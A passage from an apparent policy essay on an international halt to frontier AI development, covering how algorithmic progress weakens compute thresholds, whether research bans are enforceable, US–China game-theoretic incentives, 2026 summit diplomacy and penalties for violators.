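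Newer estimates of the rate differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a gain of 1.57 times a year. At that rate, the hundredfold fall takes 10.2 years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed a gain of about 2.1 times a year up to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale of ability and estimated six times a year, with a range from one to 50. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, now guesses ten times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which forecasts a gain of about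 20 times for the following year. At that rate, the fall takes about a year and a half.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 | Years until one H100 can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded | 3 times | 4.2 | 2.5 |
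| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| MIRI | 20 times | 1.5 | 0.9 |

These studies measured different things. Patel and Han left out post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains, and their largest runs used only 10^19 operations. MIRI's figure includes post-training and tracks how much less computation a later model needs to match an earlier one's test scores. Depending on the starting score, MIRI's method gave yearly falls ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic who commented on the full version of the post called the method unreliable and noted that developers increasingly train models to do well on such tests. The same critic still forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the next year for one level of ability. Drafters should probably plan for the computation needed to fall several-fold each year and prepare for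 a tenfold fall.

The faster estimates may exaggerate the danger during a halt. They measure how quickly developers catch up to existing abilities, which is easier once someone has built a larger model. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the training computation. Ho notes that distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't let developers reach higher ones. Because a halt would prevent developers from training larger models to distil, it would slow the development of new abilities more than the spread of existing ones.

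### Sudden advances

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A similar discovery during a halt would, without warning, cut the computation needed for a capability from 10^24 operations to about 1.4 × 10^23. Reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, though they cost more to run.

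Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for such jumps in past data and found that the pace of improvement in leading models had nearly doubled from about April 2024. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. A treaty body could use it to decide when to investigate, but the method relies on a steady supply of new frontier models, which a halt would cut off. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would instead test the models that developers may still train, those using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and watch for unexpected improvement.

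The draft's safety margin against such surprises is small. Scher and colleagues set the ban at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. At the threefold rate, algorithmic progress eliminates that margin in a year. Sixteen months have passed, so a legal training run today could probably produce a somewhat better model than DeepSeek-V3. That model would still be far behind the current frontier, but a government that copied the 2025 draft's limit would get a looser treaty than Scher and colleagues intended.

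### Inference and modified models

A training limit also misses abilities that a model gains after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that extra computing power during inference could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. He saw the main obstacle as the fact that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, but he also showed a case in which results kept improving as the computation grew 10,000-fold.

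None of the legal thresholds reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty on inference. The paper lists other ways to get a frontier-level model without a frontier-sized training run, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing models. Ansari says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations before the treaty, 1% is 10^23, which is the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. The draft would therefore stop major rebuilding of such a model but permit most ordinary fine-tuning.

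Aguirre's plan does limit inference, but its cap on speed would weaken too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling prices of openly available models to estimate how quickly inference becomes more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the result as roughly a threefold gain per year. If that rate continued, a system running at Aguirre's cap could do about 100 times as much useful work after 4.2 years.

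### AI that does AI research

All of these rates come from periods when people did most of the research. If AI takes over the work, progress could speed up while the limits on training stayed the same. Epoch AI's Ho doubts that automating AI research would speed up progress enormously, but he gives about a 15% chance that it would lead to something like a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. A training run that now needs 10^24 operations would then need 10^19. One H100 could perform that many in under three hours, so a chip inspectorate could not prevent such a run.

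Several bottlenecks make such a jump less likely. New methods may need larger and larger experiments. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back millions of virtual researchers. Training data could also run short, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow an acceleration without stopping it. Patel and Han found that, over six years, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. They pass on a suggestion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve data quickly by training models on different data sets and comparing the results.

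MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before this point. But AI already does a large share of the research at Anthropic, so a treaty signed today would need controls on inference from the start. Scher and colleagues accept that such controls are needed for any model that can substantially automate AI development.

### The case for restricting research

Prevention researchers conclude that governments must restrict some research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without such restrictions, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They doubt that this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable. They also worry that a compute threshold might completely miss a different approach to AI that needs few chips.

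Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- training methods that spread a run across unmonitored sites or evade the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would divide this work into controlled research, which they would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. For any training run above 10^22 operations, developers could use only methods on an approved list.

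The argument for some restriction on research is sound if the halt has to last for decades, because at any of the rates in the table a fixed threshold becomes far weaker within that time. The argument is less compelling for a short pause. At the threefold rate, the computation needed would fall about ninefold during a two-year halt, and a government could allow for that by setting the first limit nine times lower. At the tenfold rate, it would have to set the limit 100 times lower, which for MIRI's draft means 10^22. Whether a drafter needs to restrict research at all therefore depends largely on the length of the halt and the rate of progress.

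### Whether a research ban could work

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing power used in the original experiments behind 36 innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about 11 hours.

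This makes a research ban look unenforceable. Eight H100s are half of what MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, reports no known method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A few people could violate the ban using hardware they were allowed to own. Barnett, also of MIRI, concludes that limits on computing power would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that governments would need to combine them with legal restrictions.

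Gundlach and colleagues tested how much algorithmic innovations helped at different scales. In small training runs, all the improvements they considered made training less than 100 times more efficient in total, well below the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had found for 2012 to 2023. They could explain much of the gap with two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They estimated that, at the scale typical of 2023, the move to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, the better balance by 3.7, and everything else they included by 2.6.

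A ban is easier to enforce if future algorithmic breakthroughs bring larger gains at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a small training run and multiplies it by 1,000 in a very large one. Researchers would have to test such a method at many scales to learn its value, and the larger tests would need clusters that inspectors have a better chance of finding. A hidden laboratory might invent the method without realizing how valuable it was. Practitioners also say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory with few chips would waste much of its effort.

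The two findings are compatible, because Barnett measured how much compute it took to develop an invention, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much it helped at different scales. The transformer took little compute to invent and became far more valuable at larger scales. Those scales are still small enough to be a problem for inspectors. The 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues used was 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about nine days. An exempt cluster could therefore have benefited from almost all of the gain they describe. They also detected the transformer's growing advantage with experiments no larger than about 10^18 operations.

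Both studies have gaps. Barnett did not count failed experiments or most later testing at scale, so innovations often took more computation than he estimated, though researchers who were short of chips would probably use them more carefully. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, and they did not study post-training or run their own experiments on data. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, Barnett also found that the amount used to develop one was growing about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. This trend is probably the best evidence that a ban could become easier to enforce, although people who spent a halt looking for innovations that need little computation might find them.

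The number of people involved is more encouraging. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier AI, though the figure could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Scher and colleagues earlier estimated that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff, and they report a common belief that only hundreds are critical. Governments could monitor a group of that size, though this would affect the researchers' privacy and freedom. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

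Most researchers would probably obey a ban, and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a drop to 10% would stretch the hundredfold fall from about four years to 42. But progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers might duplicate less work, and they might include the most determined ones or have a government behind them. If the speed of progress fell only with the square root of effort, the hundredfold fall would take about 13 years. Either delay would be valuable, but 13 years is too short for a halt meant to last decades.

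Automation could make the estimate irrelevant, because one person with enough chips could run thousands of AI systems that do research. Scher notes that these systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than people, but that governments could monitor them closely with fewer legal and moral objections. He suggests using classifiers to scan what models write for signs of banned research, which would work only on chips that inspectors had already found.

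A more practical aim is to stop anyone from using a forbidden discovery in a large data centre. Inspectors would review the code for each large training run and refuse any method they did not recognise. A hidden group could still invent a new method, but it could not run it on monitored chips. It would need a secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. A research ban can therefore probably keep new methods out of most of the world's computing power, but it cannot guarantee that nobody develops or uses them.

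### Whether a treaty can rest on a number that ages

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computation and danger is uncertain and keeps changing. Her criticism applies especially to treaties, which take years to negotiate and are hard to amend. On the faster estimates, a limit could lose most of its effect before enough countries had ratified it. Lowering the limit repeatedly would also bring ever smaller clusters under inspection. At the threefold rate, an exemption for 16 H100s would have to shrink to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

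Some supporters of thresholds accept much of this. *Beyond Training* treats thresholds as a useful first screen for powerful models and says governments should combine them with controls on what happens after training. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if algorithms keep improving, governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible eventually, for example when a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. It concludes that limits work only for a time, which is a reason to adopt them early and to slow the research that weakens them.

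Supporters of MIRI's draft can also reply that its numbers are not fixed. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the thresholds, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the research ban. But these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them, and either the United States or China could block approval. If the two governments disagreed about a new discovery, the old, looser limit would return. A drafter could reverse this default by having the training limit fall on a published schedule unless both governments voted to stop it. That would favour safety during a deadlock, though it would also ban some harmless work if algorithmic progress turned out to be slow.

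Critics have a stronger case against a treaty that relies on thresholds alone than against one that also restricts research. A treaty with only thresholds might last just a few years. How long one with research restrictions would last depends on how quickly researchers can make progress with few chips, which nobody has measured directly. Epoch AI suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers are short of computing power. A government could do this before any treaty by giving one team 16 H100s and a similar team thousands, then testing both teams' methods in large training runs. If the team with 16 chips kept up, a training limit would have to be lowered often, even with a research ban in force. If that team fell far behind, the limit would itself slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective.

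## Getting the United States and China to stop together

A country that stops developing AI may give the lead to a rival that continues. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) cites both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Even Dario Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not.

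### Unilateral, conditional and bilateral halts

The China objection is strongest against a unilateral halt, which binds one country whatever the others do. The Sanders-Casar bill would impose such a halt, though even Scher and colleagues think it might gain only about six months.

A conditional halt takes effect only when other countries accept the same limits. The first country to commit gives up nothing until then, so it doesn't fall behind by waiting for the others. Leahy and Alfour favour this approach for everything except superintelligence. They make that exception because they think nobody could control a superintelligence, so a country that built one would endanger its own government along with everyone else's.

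That reasoning fails for anyone who thinks China might build superintelligence and keep control of it. The exception is also hard to confine to superintelligence, because a law has to take effect before the system exists. If a country restricted automated AI research early, as ControlAI's British draft would, it would slow down somewhat while its rivals did not.

In a bilateral deal, such as the first stage of MIRI's draft treaty, both countries stop and inspect each other. The China objection then becomes a worry about cheating, and how serious it is depends on how quickly inspectors would notice.

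Anthropic's proposal falls between a conditional halt and a bilateral deal. Its June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, called for a slowdown or temporary pause in which well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions, with verification. In practice, that would require both the United States and China, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out.

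### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts can measure the American lead by comparing the best models on a given day. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Qi, and models from the two countries have traded first place on various rankings since early 2025. The index's 2025 edition took its figure from a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the new figure has the same basis, it means a gap of about 40 points between models rated around 1,500, and under the site's rating formula users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small gap between chatbots, but weak evidence of how the models compare on long research tasks, which few of those users would set.

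Analysts can also measure the lead in time. They take the best Chinese model's score and count how many months earlier an American model first reached it. The six-month lead that Scher and colleagues mention is of this kind, though they wrote in 2025. A figure in months is more useful to a legislator because it is roughly how long the United States could slow down without losing first place.

Both methods rely on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to about 40 organisations, so public scores can understate what American companies have. Chinese companies tend to release their models for anyone to download. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found that two of this summer's releases, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models and were much cheaper to run. JPMorgan still judged that the United States led in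 capability.

The American lead in chips is much larger. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of them (Chhabra, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). Those figures imply about 400 times as much new computing power. The gap between the two countries' AI industries is smaller than that, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American-designed chips. Chhabra was also arguing for stricter export controls, which would help his employer. But he conceded that China was ahead in electricity, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He thought China meaningfully lagged only in computing power.

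A year later, Bessent similarly said that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". He said that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Chinese developers make up for some of the shortage by distilling American models into their own. Chhabra called this freeloading and thought it kept Chinese laboratories close behind. Leahy and Alfour add that faster American development also speeds up China, because American companies publish techniques, guard their systems poorly and sell access to their best models.

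Distillation therefore weakens the China objection. The six-month figure measures how fast a Chinese company can follow while American companies keep producing models to copy. If American companies stopped, a Chinese company could catch up with the last American model but would then have to make further advances on its own, with fewer chips. Overtaking would probably take longer than catching up. How much longer depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, and the strongest claims about that come mostly from American companies with a stake in the answer.

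### When each side would rather stop

According to *MAD problem*, an article on AI diplomacy, neither government wants to slow down and risk giving the other an advantage. A simple example shows when that fear should determine a country's choice. Two countries each choose to race or to halt. A country scores 100 if it safely builds superintelligence first, 40 if its rival does, 80 if both halt, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a country that races alone always wins. The risk of catastrophe, p, is the same whether one country races or both do.

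If both countries race, each can expect 70 × (1 − p), since 70 is the average of 100 and 40. If only one races, it can expect 100 × (1 − p) and the other can expect 40 × (1 − p).

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Both race | Race alone | Halt alone | Both halt | Confidence in the rival needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 90 | 36 | 80 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 56 | 80 | 32 | 80 | Complete certainty |
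| 30% | 49 | 70 | 28 | 80 | 68% |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 33% |

Below 20%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would score more if both halted. Above 20%, a country that expects its rival to halt does better by halting too, so a mutual halt is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because if one country races, the other always does better by racing too. Which outcome occurs depends on trust. If q is the probability that the rival will halt, halting is the better choice when q is at least 30(1 − p) ÷ (80 − 70(1 − p)). The last column shows this threshold.

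The scores are invented, and changing them changes the result a good deal:

| Change to the example | Risk above which a mutual halt is stable | Confidence needed at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 68% |
| Catastrophe scores −300 | 5% | 17% |
| Mutual halt scores 95 | 5% | 46% |
| Mutual halt scores 60 | 40% | No amount is enough |
| Rival's safe win scores 0 | 20% | 78% |
| Rival's safe win scores 70 | 20% | 51% |
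| One country would win 80% of races | 20% | 77% for the leader, 46% for the other |

The score for catastrophe matters most. In the original example, catastrophe is only 40 points worse than a safe Chinese victory, which many people would think absurd if catastrophe means extinction. If catastrophe scores −300, a mutual halt is stable when the risk of catastrophe is above 5%, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues. If it scores 0, racing is the better choice at the same 5% risk. So two legislators can accept the same forecast and still disagree about a halt, because they disagree about how bad losing to China would be compared with catastrophe.

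Fear of losing doesn't change the 20% threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that has halted. But it does raise how confident a country must be that its rival will halt too before it agrees to halt. The country in the lead needs more confidence than the one behind, because it gives up better odds of winning. This is one reason to expect the United States to insist on stricter inspection than China does.

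Assuming that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do probably makes a halt look more stable than it would be. A country without a competitor could be more careful. If the risk were 10% with one country racing and 30% with both, a lone racer would expect 90, more than the 80 from a mutual halt, and each country would want to race whatever the other did. Each country also acts on its own estimate of the risk. If Washington put it at 30% and Beijing at 10%, Beijing would race in the original example, and Washington would do better to race as well.

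Inspection, by contrast, makes the halt more stable, and with these scores fast detection can do more for stability than agreement about the danger. Suppose each country would notice cheating immediately and start racing again. Instead of 100 × (1 − p), a country that cheated would then expect 70 × (1 − p), which is less than 80 at any level of risk. Both countries would keep to the halt even if they thought superintelligence was perfectly safe. If inspectors were slower, and a cheat gained enough of a head start to win three races in four, the halt would hold only if the risk were above about 6%.

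The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in the model chooses how much care to take, and a team that takes less care moves faster. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each would hate to see another win. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners. If this is right, governments should be careful about exchanging information on how capable their AI systems are before they have agreed on any limits. Information about how to test those systems seems safer to share.

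The discussion so far treats each country as a single player. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American AI leaders cite China as the reason they cannot stop, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. Congress could relieve that pressure without China's cooperation by setting a common pace for American companies, at least until the slowdown had used up the US lead over China.

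### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The payoffs above assume that China wants to build superintelligence first, but the evidence for this is mixed. Leahy and Alfour say that the Chinese company Alibaba explicitly pursues superintelligence, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that Chinese laboratories can get close to the frontier. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative", but those words could apply as easily to robots and factory software as to superintelligence.

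Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government mostly wants AI for its economy. According to *MAD problem*, some Americans in the technology industry think the first self-improving model could bring an enormous strategic advantage, while Chinese experts tend to see AI as the key to economic growth. Chhabra himself told the Senate that China was "expressly focused on adoption", including in robotics. JPMorgan's analysts found that Chinese companies were competing on cost, openness and distribution. If the Chinese government expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, it would have little reason to let its companies give their best models away.

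The weak demand for H200s is harder to interpret. A country racing to superintelligence would presumably buy every good chip it could get, but Bessent says China wants to build its own supply instead. A government would do that if it cared more about independence than about the next two years, but also if it expected a long race in which Washington might cut off supplies at any time. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November.

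The public evidence supports the claim that China is competing hard in AI much better than the claim that its government is racing to superintelligence. Chinese intentions could also change. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would be near first place, and their government might see an opportunity it had not sought. The evidence therefore does little to strengthen the case for a unilateral halt, but it does make a deal look more achievable. A government that mainly wants cheap, useful AI loses less from a ban on superintelligence, as long as the limit is high enough not to restrict its industry. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would stop Chinese companies from training models like those they now give away, but Aguirre's cap of 10^27 probably would not.

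### How Chinese officials and scholars read calls to slow down

Many Chinese commentators see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt at containment, and Qi's article in Global Times quotes several of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks American companies are nervous about Chinese progress and "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them a decisive lead. When asked about the same calls, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development. Global Times chooses experts who suit its editorial line, so the article is better evidence of what the Chinese state wants readers to hear than of what Chinese specialists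 think in private.

Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai who has taken part in many discussions with American scholars, said that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defence, think safety talks are a trap to slow China's development. They point to Trump's loosening of US AI rules as proof. Jiang himself favours continued engagement (News Times, *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race*, 2026).

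The Fudan analysis of Anthropic's proposal makes the most detailed case for suspicion. Anthropic published its call for a pause three days after filing confidentially to go public, and five days later it released two new models. It expressed only a vague willingness to slow its own work. According to press reports cited in the analysis, the company had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency plan offensive cyber operations. A second Fudan University article notes that in May, weeks before proposing a pause for everyone, Anthropic had urged the US government to slow China's AI development.

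Those facts are good reasons to doubt Anthropic's motives, but they don't show that a mutual halt would be bad for China, since a self-interested company can propose something that also benefits its rival. The Fudan researchers have stronger objections about feasibility. They argue that there is no agreed standard for checking a pause, that models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI. The last objection is less serious for a ban on very large training runs, which few of those groups could afford.

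Chinese critics also fairly complain that a halt would preserve the American lead. If both countries stopped, the United States would keep the better models and far more chips, and it could restart faster if the deal collapsed. Beijing might therefore score a mutual halt at 60 while Washington scores it at 80. In the example, China would then need to believe the risk was above 40% for a halt to be stable. American negotiators could raise China's score by offering, for example, access to existing models or looser controls on chips for permitted uses. Amodei's plan would do the opposite by combining the slowdown with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

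### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but the talks stalled. Trump and Xi discussed it again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

Expectations rose before their next meeting, in Washington in September, because American AI leaders had just called for a slowdown. An Atlantic Council headline said not to count on the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to rule it out either (Atlantic Council, *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). On the morning of the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded somewhat less relaxed and urged safeguards to keep AI under human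 control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), but neither leader supported a slowdown.

The summit did produce plans for a dialogue on AI in November and for a channel through which the two governments could tell each other about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports no major breakthroughs but says some experts thought the steps were important. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In that name, "super intelligence" means AI in general, as it does elsewhere when Trump uses the term.

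On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, and he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

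Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions again. Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xi again asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

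Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xi and President Biden had made a similar commitment about the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. The new agreement is broader, but it covers how militaries use AI and doesn't limit what anyone may build. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

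By early December 2026, the two governments had a channel for warnings, a dialogue, a military principle and some undefined guardrails, none of which restricts AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of the agenda.

Analysts disagree about how much to ask of these talks. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote before the May summit that 2026 was a much better time to begin than 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for a modest exchange of technical practice rather than an arms-control negotiation. They would limit it to shared problems such as cyberattacks, AI assistance with weapons, and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American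 models. They also want technical experts in both delegations, which they think would avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks.

Their plan has the best chance of producing something soon, and it could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. But it excludes the concessions that might persuade China to accept a halt. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence could start with their agenda, as long as it didn't promise to limit itself to that agenda.

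The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, is more worried about delay. It warns that important groups may not take coordinated pacing seriously until the American or Chinese government treats it as at least possible. Companies and researchers are waiting for a signal from governments, while Johnson and Bessent cite China's lack of restraint as a reason not to give one.

### Writing the condition

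A conditional law is one way for a country to give that signal without falling behind. Congress could pass a limit on training now that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent limit and admits inspectors. In the two-player example, a country with such a law matches its rival's choice to race or halt, so it never gets the low score for halting alone.

The choice of trigger determines whether the law ever takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has never come into force. The United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it. ControlAI's "critical mass" trigger avoids giving dozens of countries a veto, but a bill must define the phrase. The shortest workable list is probably the United States and China, with a separate date for other countries that host large chip clusters.

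Drafters also have to decide who declares that the condition has been met. If it is the president, one who opposes a halt could refuse to make the declaration even if China has complied. If the law requires only China's signature, China could sign and then cheat. A better trigger would be a finding by an independent technical body that inspectors have had access to a stated share of China's large data centres, with a deadline for Congress to reject the finding. The law should also say when the limit lapses if access ends, because the example depends on each side being able to resume before the other gets far ahead by cheating.

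The serious weakness of a conditional law is that nothing slows down while each country waits for the other. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the wait could last until it is built. Some domestic rules in the meantime would reduce the danger a little and make the offer more believable. The sceptics Jiang describes think Washington is "talking about one thing but doing the other". That accusation would be harder to make if the American government already required its own companies to accept testing and inspectors, and the country's lead of several months gives it some room to begin.

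## Dealing with violators

A halt can fail even after the United States and China have agreed to it. A company may continue the banned work in secret, a government may cheat, or a third country may refuse to sign. No court can punish a government the way it can punish a company, so treaty drafters have had to plan for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

### Companies and their staff

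The Sanders-Casar bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes this as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the longest prison terms would apply only in some cases. The penalties also cover attempts to break or get around the ban, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Bernie Sanders' office. Covering attempts matters more here than in most criminal laws, because the police might be unable to arrest someone who had already built a superintelligence.

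Harsher sentences seem to prevent less crime than most legislators assume. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found good evidence that people respond to the likelihood of being caught, but little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters them further. Most of this research is about ordinary crime, and executives may weigh the risks more carefully than burglars do. But *What Works?* (2016), a review of corporate crime studies by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found that punishment alone had little consistent effect there either. The clearest results came when regulators combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties.

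On this evidence, Congress would gain more by improving detection than by doubling a ten-year sentence. A company could hardly hide a training run on 100,000 chips from its suppliers, its electricity company and hundreds of staff, but a few researchers with eight chips could probably work on forbidden methods unnoticed. Long prison sentences may still help indirectly, because they give engineers a strong reason to report a secret project or refuse to join it.

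The threat to dissolve a company is hard to believe if the company is Google, since billions of people use its search engine and email. The usual warning is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. Most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work, and three years later the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. The threat is more credible against a company that makes only AI, but if that company were dissolved, someone else would acquire its chips, its staff and the weights of its illegal models. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A drafter should also specify who takes custody of illegal models that are not superintelligent. Officials would probably be more willing to suspend a company's charter and switch off its chips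 than to dissolve it, so that threat might be a stronger deterrent.

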